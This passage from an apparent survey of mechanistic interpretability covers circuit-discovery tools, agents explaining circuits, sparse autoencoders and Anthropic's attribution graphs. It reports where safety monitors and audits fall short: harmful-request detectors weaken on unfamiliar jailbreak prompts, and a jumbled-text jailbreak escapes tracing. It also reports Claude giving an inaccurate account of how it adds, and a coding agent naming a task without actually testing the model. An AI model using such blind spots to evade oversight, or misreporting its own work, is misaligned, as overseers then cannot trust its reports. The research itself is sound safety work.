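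Yin and colleagues also ran CircuitLasso on Gemma-2-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. It took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a rival method, but it only selected features, all in a single layer, that helped predict a person's profession from a biography. The only circuit they traced through several layers was in GPT-2 small.

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) released CircuitKIT, a software library that puts 13 search algorithms behind one interface. A user can supply a spreadsheet of prompts, search for a circuit in a model with billions of parameters, test it, and use it to decide which parts of the model to delete or retrain. They tested one algorithm on two tasks in six models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. When they replaced activations outside each circuit with those from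 a contrasting prompt, the circuits recovered at least 91% of the behaviour.

But these circuits kept 70% of each model's components, so they simplify very little. When the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the scores ranged from 24% to 100%. In under five minutes, including testing, they found a circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for refusing harmful requests. On the first test, it recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse. When they set the rest of the model to zero, the circuit's tendency to refuse harmful requests was lower than the full model's tendency to refuse harmless ones.

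A search can also score highly without finding the familiar mechanism. On a task about indirect objects in GPT-2 small, one algorithm scored 89% and 100% on the two tests, but none of its 15 top-ranked components was among the 15 well-known heads that Seth and colleagues used for comparison.

### Explaining what the parts do

Someone still has to interpret the important components once they are identified. Lieberum and colleagues described their work as very labour-intensive and called for more automation. Researchers may also have to repeat the work for each model, since *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits differed between models of about a billion parameters.

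AI agents could take over some of this work. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They gave agents circuits that had already been located and asked what each component did. The test used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the researchers knew the right explanations. For each component, the agent examined activations, proposed a hypothesis and wrote code to test it by intervening on the model. It had up to three attempts to find a hypothesis that passed. It then gave each component one of five role labels, described its function and explained what the whole circuit did.

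| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role labels are the easiest part, since an agent that always chose the most common label would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are closer to what a researcher needs, and the best agent scored only 0.59 on them. Khan and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. The models more often went wrong when testing their hypotheses, because the experiment did not address the whole hypothesis or the code failed.

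An agent can also describe the task correctly without understanding the circuit, because it sees examples of the inputs and outputs. The researchers gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the task as often as the agent that followed the procedure, but it intervened on the model for only 15 of the 31 circuits, and for four it never loaded the model.

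The circuits in this test had about two components on average. Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a more realistic circuit with ten components, which earlier researchers had found in Llama-3-8B for adding three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the small circuits best, got seven of the ten wrong. It often concluded that a component caused the answer just because the component's activations were correlated with the answer.

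Agents also struggled with a larger circuit of 64 heads in LLaMA-7B that tracks the contents of boxes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a test that doesn't rely on a human explanation as the standard. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping of the heads scored 0.17 and random groupings scored −0.24. Groupings from an agent that designed its own experiments averaged −0.13, slightly worse than the −0.09 for a model that only read a fixed set of results.

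Published explanations can be unreliable too. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. When the human researchers checked 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

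## Sparse autoencoders and the features they recover

Language models have polysemantic neurons too, and these make poor building blocks for circuits. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They looked for units that would work better than neurons.

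The Anthropic researchers first tried to train models without superposition by forcing most neurons to stay inactive. The neurons still had several meanings, because this can lower the model's loss. Suppose four equally common situations are followed by the tokens A, B, C and D respectively, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model can predict A with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in the first two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. The researchers therefore left the language model as it was and trained a second network to translate its activations into more readable units.

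### How a sparse autoencoder works

That second network is a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites an activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature *i* is, using a set of weights **e**ᵢ and a bias *b*ᵢ:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

Its decoder gives each feature a direction **d**ᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to those activations, along with a constant vector **c**:

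**x̂** = **c** + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms, the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The number λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Multiplying by the length ‖**d**ᵢ‖ prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty simply by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They name them afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate them most.

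The earlier case of three features stored in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. The features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder and decoder both use those directions, with no biases and λ = 0.1.

| Active features | Stored vector | Activations | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
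| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The penalty leads training to these directions. A dictionary with directions along the two axes could also reconstruct feature 2 exactly, but it would need two active features, with activations of 0.5 and 0.87, which would raise the penalty from 0.10 to 0.137.

The penalty also makes autoencoders systematically underestimate how active their features are. In the first row, lowering the activation from 1 to 0.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.095, so the total loss falls to 0.0975. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by using a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations on each input.

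### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

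An autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on their effect on the model's output, so a feature's effect on the output is an independent check on its interpretation. When the researchers removed the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. They also found a very similar feature in a second transformer trained from a different random start. The original feature did not fire on some Arabic text, including some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead.

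In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Until then, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

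Another feature responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not to a spelling mistake in ordinary English. Turning it up made the model produce an error message for correct code, and turning it down on buggy code made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug.

These results raised hopes of circuits made of readable features. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". Of all the active features, one for wanting time alone and one for sadness did the most to make "sad" more likely than "happy". This is a readable intermediate step in a production model. It is still far from a circuit, because it covers a single layer on a single prompt and doesn't show how the model computed either feature.

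The same study showed that its dictionaries were incomplete. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. Nearly two-thirds of its 34 million features were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers also found that a concept gets its own feature only if it is common enough, and they estimated that one occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. They thought finding every feature in every layer would take far more computation than training Claude had taken.

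### What the reconstruction leaves out

A direct way to measure what an autoencoder misses is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this for one layer of GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

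The same autoencoder looks much better on an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros. On this measure, it recovered 98.2% of the performance. But replacing the activations with zeros damages the model so severely that a harmful reconstruction can still score well. If zeros raised the loss from 2 to 12, for example, a reconstruction that raised it to 2.18 would score 98.2%, even though an increase of 0.18 is large for a language model. The compute figure is more informative, but it covers a replacement at only one layer. A complete account would need to explain every layer, and the errors might build up.

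A larger dictionary would reduce the loss. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggested that a full map of a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. Whether size alone would be enough depends on what the error consists of. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a simple linear formula can predict a large fraction of the error from the original activations, so that fraction isn't random noise. Some of it may be features that a bigger dictionary would pick up. Autoencoders trained on the remainder do worse, so it probably contains fewer undiscovered features of the usual kind, but it still affects the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

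Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of the four types of autoencoder tested captured about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Autoencoders may do better on real language models, but the true features of a real model aren't known, so they can't be used to detect such a failure.

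### Dictionaries that disagree

Researchers have no list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder against, but they can check whether two autoencoders learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two autoencoders to make the overall match as close as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0).

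Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B. For smaller dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%, and when the researchers compared nine dictionaries for that model, about 35% of the features appeared in just one. Many of these unshared features were quite readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other dictionary responded to stray characters inside longer words. So even a readable feature may not appear in another training run.

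These were TopK autoencoders, and autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more often. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found that the features which reappear across runs account for most of the reconstruction and predictive performance. Unstable features each contribute little and tend to respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

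Even the unstable features partly reflect structure in the language model. Suppose a model stores some quantity as a position in a plane, like the circles in modular addition. One dictionary might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. The closest pairs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's test, even though both dictionaries span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features arise in this way. This makes the disagreement less alarming, but it also means that the individual features are products of the autoencoder and not parts of the language model.

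Features also change with the size of the dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two features in the next and eleven in the largest. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed that larger dictionaries do more than divide broad concepts into finer ones, so choosing a dictionary size is not simply choosing a level of detail.

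Researchers moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked the reconstruction error. In some cases the error rose because the new feature duplicated something already there, and in others it fell because the smaller dictionary had been missing that information altogether. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features for GPT-2 small had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and a dictionary of 768 had nothing like it.

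Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault of merging concepts. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two directions at right angles, each active at strength 1. Using two features adds 2λ to the sparsity penalty. A single "blue square" feature adds only about 1.41λ, because the sum of the two directions has length √2. An autoencoder with enough features therefore achieves a lower loss by learning one feature for each of the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes than by learning six features for the individual colours and shapes.

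Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training another autoencoder on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It split an Albert Einstein feature into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given a feature's parts could pick the right feature out of five 73% of the time, but the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The researchers concluded that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they were unsure whether such a list exists. They recommended trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

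### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a task people already wanted done, detecting whether a user was asking for something harmful from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

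They made this harder by adding jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply, to some harmful requests. They also turned some alarming prompts into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples. The final test used prompts from other collections, along with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

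The researchers compared the autoencoder's detectors with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The detectors did the same with a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts because it can use the whole activation vector. They expected the autoencoder's detectors to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

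Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. No single feature could fit even the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features handled familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

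The reconstruction omitted some of the necessary information. The researchers trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations and measured how much lower these probes scored than probes trained on the real activations.

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

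The loss is negligible until the prompts change, which is when a safety monitor would matter most.

This doesn't prove that the features were false. "Harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many things, and then even a perfect dictionary would have no short description of it. Smith and colleagues admitted that, in hindsight, they were not sure an ideal autoencoder should have won. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because its features had helped to clean the data. An early version of the training set had questions only among the harmless prompts, which the researchers noticed because a question-mark feature was one of the best detectors. If they hadn't fixed this, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks too.

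The team nevertheless gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, because their result agreed with several others and convincing successes were rare. This was an early part of a wider change of strategy at Google DeepMind. The team kept the autoencoders as a tool and thought others should continue to study their limitations, but suspected the field had invested too much in them.

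### A wider comparison with simple probes

A single task could give an unrepresentative result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines and telling human writing from a chatbot's. They concentrated on conditions where readable features ought to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

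For the first two conditions, the researchers tested whether adding an autoencoder-based method to five standard ones improved results. They chose the best method for each dataset using validation data, then applied it to the test data. Adding the autoencoder method brought no meaningful improvement on average. Validation results are a poor guide when labels are wrong or test data is altered, so for those conditions the researchers compared an autoencoder detector directly with an ordinary linear one, and it did not do better. In normal conditions, the autoencoder method beat the standard methods on 2.2% of the datasets.

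One apparently clear feature, for mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. On French translations its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its label fit the text people had looked at but was too broad for other text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature did work across languages, so researchers have to check each feature separately.

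Kantamneni and colleagues also found that the autoencoder's apparent advantage could depend on a weak baseline. When the autoencoder could use every token in a prompt instead of just the last, it outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of the datasets they tried. That fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to use every token. The researchers pointed out that detection is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a model's true features might give only a mild advantage in detection.

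### Finding what nobody was looking for

A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so someone must already have thought of the concept. *Position* (2025), which defends sparse autoencoders, argues that the negative results concern concepts known in advance, and that the method's strength is discovering unknown ones. A researcher might use the method to find out what biases a model's decisions, or what in a medical record predicts a patient's health.

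Templeton and colleagues had already found a feature that they said they might not have thought to look for. They asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When they amplified this feature, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. This was one hand-picked prompt, but a probe for a predefined list of concepts could easily have missed the feature.

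Discovery is harder to test than detection because nobody has a list of the unknown concepts to check against. Simple methods may also be good at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoder features to discover that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and that in another dataset AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. They then found that an ordinary linear classifier could reveal both problems, but they already knew from the autoencoder what to look for, so this doesn't establish that they would have noticed the problems without it. They also acknowledged that a classifier finds one overall pattern, while an autoencoder can separate several.

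Researchers still use sparse autoencoders widely in 2026, mostly for tasks that need a useful set of features but not a complete one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites recent work that uses them to select training data, build search systems and steer models towards refusing requests. Transcoders, which imitate what an MLP layer computes, have replaced them in much of the work on tracing how a model reaches an answer, although some researchers argue that neurons never needed replacing as the unit of analysis. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses sparse features as a fixed set of coordinates for comparing different models. When two models behave differently, an auditor can link the difference to particular features and intervene on them to test whether they cause it.

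## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one layer, but not how the model computed them or what it does with them. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing these connections through a whole model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced other features and the output.

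### Replacing the MLP layers

It is hard to trace signals between autoencoder features because a signal from one feature to a later one may pass through several MLP layers, which have polysemantic neurons and non-linear functions. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers can then follow these features instead of the layer's neurons.

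Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If **x**ₖ is the residual stream at layer *k*, the feature activations there are

**a**ₖ = JumpReLU(**E**ₖ**x**ₖ)

where **E**ₖ holds the encoder weights and JumpReLU replaces any number below a learned threshold with zero. The predicted output of MLP layer *l* adds up the contributions from all features up to that layer:

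**ŷ**ₗ = **D**₁ₗ**a**₁ + **D**₂ₗ**a**₂ + … + **D**ₗₗ**a**ₗ

Training penalises reconstruction error and active features, as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and one cross-layer feature can represent the whole sequence. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer.

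Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder, while keeping the original attention layers, produces a replacement model. The researchers built one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. Its most likely next token matched that of the original model 50% of the time. This test excluded the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

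The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model, so Haiku's replacement model may agree with the original less often.

### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt they study. The full procedure has six steps:

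1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream. Hold these fixed from now on.
2. At each layer and token, add an error node containing whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.
3. Calculate how much each feature, input token and error node contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Prune the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
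5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change the activations of some groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the second step, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original because the researchers have added back what was missing, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

The third step is exact because, with the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, each feature affects the next only through additions and multiplications by constants. For example, a "say Austin" feature might receive 2 from a Texas feature (activation 4 times weight 0.5), 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature (activation 3 times weight 0.4), and 0.8 from an error node. These contributions add up to its total input of 4.

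A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of connections by a factor of 500, but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph is often still too large to take in, so the researchers group features. In a prompt about an acronym, for instance, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could make all the groups they needed.

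The interventions in the last step provide evidence of varying strength. If the graph shows a direct connection from A to B, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights and the same fixed attention patterns. Effects further along, especially on the model's answer, are more informative. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation, since setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

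### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", to which it gives a probability of 98%. It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of path in the graph:

- Features for Dallas, helped by features for the word "state", activate features for Texas.
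- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals.
- The Texas and "say a capital" features both raise the logit for "Austin", partly through a group of "say Austin" features.
- A direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin" bypasses Texas.

They then suppressed each group by setting its features to −2 times their normal activation. With the Dallas features suppressed, the Texas and "say Austin" features fell to zero, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model's top answers became other state capitals, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing the "say a capital" features produced answers that were not capitals. Suppressing the "state" features had much less effect, leaving Austin at 91%.

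In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features from similar prompts about other places, such as Oakland.

| Features put in place of Texas | Strength | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

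This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, because the later part of the computation produces the capital of a different state when given one. The evidence is better for the two American states than for the other places, which needed activations strong enough to push the model far from its normal operation.

Suppressing the Texas features reduced the probability of "Austin" to 6%, so the shortcut from Dallas does not seem to be enough by itself. However, the suppression used a negative activation, which pushes the model away from Texas as well as removing the Texas signal, so this experiment may understate the shortcut's strength. The graph also shows only that Dallas features activate Texas ones, not how the weights store the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

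### 36 + 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The researchers could check their labels more thoroughly here because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they recorded what each feature did on all of them. Their labels had often been wrong when they relied on samples of ordinary text. For example, they had thought a feature detected sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

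The graph has two main paths, along with one of intermediate precision:

- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 59 activate a feature for adding numbers of about that size, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

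Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path lookup-table features, and they can show why some such step is necessary. The input to a feature is a sum of terms, some depending on the first number and some on the second, so we can write it as *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*). It follows that

[*g*(1) + *h*(4)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(3)] = [*g*(1) + *h*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left would be above its threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be above the threshold too, so the feature would also be wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect a sum in one step, so the model first needs features for particular combinations.

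Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the rest of that path but left the feature for sums near 92 largely intact. Without the "ends in 6" features, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The broad structure therefore predicts the general effects of suppression better than it predicts the exact digits.

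When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced how Claude produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, none of which corresponded to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add separately, because training rewarded correct answers. A carrying step could in principle be hidden in an error node, but the answer clearly depends on a rough estimate of the sum, which the school method does not use.

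The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in some unexpected places, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year, 1995. The journal's publication year is its volume number plus 1959, so the model had to do this kind of addition to predict it. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. At least this part of the addition circuit also works in text very different from the prompt in which they found it.

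Other researchers have described addition in language models as a version of the one-layer networks' Clock algorithm that tracks both remainders and size. Ameisen and colleagues think this account broadly agrees with theirs. However, some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves.

### How much the graphs capture

The replacement score measures how much a graph explains, as the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient and counts each step that features explain.

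Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from error nodes, and those features get 75% of their input from the input tokens and 25% from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score averages the two non-error shares, 0.80 and 0.75, weighted by each node's influence on the output (1 for the output itself and 0.8 for the features). It is (1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 ≈ 0.78.

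Ameisen and colleagues report similar scores for a sample graph from the 18-layer model, on the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone". The replacement score was 0.61, meaning that 39% of the influence on the output came from error nodes, and the completeness score was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. These scores come from one prompt, so they only illustrate how large the unexplained part can be.

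Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours.

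Attention caused many of the failures. Since the method fixes attention patterns, a graph can show what information a head moves, but not why the head attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but misses the induction mechanism, which researchers had already understood in much smaller models. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph similarly showed the model copying the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as the answer. Lieberum and colleagues had found much the same gap when studying Chinchilla.

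Other graphs failed because of error nodes. One prompt, written in jumbled letters and random capitals, asked for a password-stealing program, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where strange prompts matter most.

A graph can also miss what matters most when that is a feature staying inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore omits the "can't answer" features. Comparing it with the graph for an invented name, Michael Batkin, revealed them.

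Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that failing to find a problem using this method should provide only very modest reassurance that a model is safe. The method is better at finding unexpected mechanisms. For example, after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku began the next line, though the researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" just before the corresponding line in 25 other poems, that line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half the poems they examined, which could mean either that Haiku does not always plan or that the transcoder lacked the necessary features.

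### Tracing attention and counting characters

Attention scores are harder to trace than MLP outputs because they depend on two positions. If the query and the key each come from a sum of features, the score has one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, so 100 active features at each position give 10,000 terms.

In 2025, Anthropic extended attribution graphs to include these pairs and published the extension on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its website for interpretability research. For the sentence about Aunt Sally, the method can show that the head attends to "Sally" because a feature for the current word "Aunt" matches a feature at "Sally" that records the previous word. This restores the step missing from the original graph but gives researchers many more interactions to interpret.

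*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in October 2025, examined how Haiku breaks lines in the right places when it continues a text with lines of fixed width, a skill that depends heavily on attention. If the lines are 40 characters wide and the current one has 35, an eight-letter word has to go on the next line. Haiku receives tokens rather than letters, yet it must count the characters so far, infer the width from earlier lines and account for the next word's length.

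The researchers found that Haiku represents the character count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Sparse features each cover one stretch of the curve. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, so that the two align when the line is nearly full. Later, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions, so a linear rule can determine whether the word fits. The researchers confirmed parts of this account by intervening on the model and found character sequences that disrupted the count.

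This account covers many texts and line widths, so it is closer to a general circuit than a trace of one prompt is. It also suggests that features are not always the simplest description. A list of features for different character counts is harder to understand than one curve. Sparse autoencoders can similarly divide a plane into arbitrary directions.

### When a transcoder misstates the mechanism

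A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. Cross-layer transcoders are more likely to do this because they are designed to shorten chains of features. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph left this out, so if the original model works this way, the graph is wrong about the mechanism.

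The sparsity penalty is another source of error, as Anthropic showed in 2025 with a toy model. Suppose a layer computes the absolute values |x₁| and |x₂|, and the input (1, 1) is very common. A transcoder can use fewer active features by learning a single one, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), that correctly outputs (1, 1) for this input. But if x₁ changes to −1, the real layer still outputs (1, 1), while this feature switches off. A researcher who saw only the common input would conclude that the layer recognises a particular combination, when it actually handles the two numbers separately.

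Ameisen and colleagues looked for such discrepancies in the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They then made the same changes to the original model and to the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers, even with larger dictionaries. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. The graphs are therefore more reliable about nearby steps than about long chains.

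### Open models

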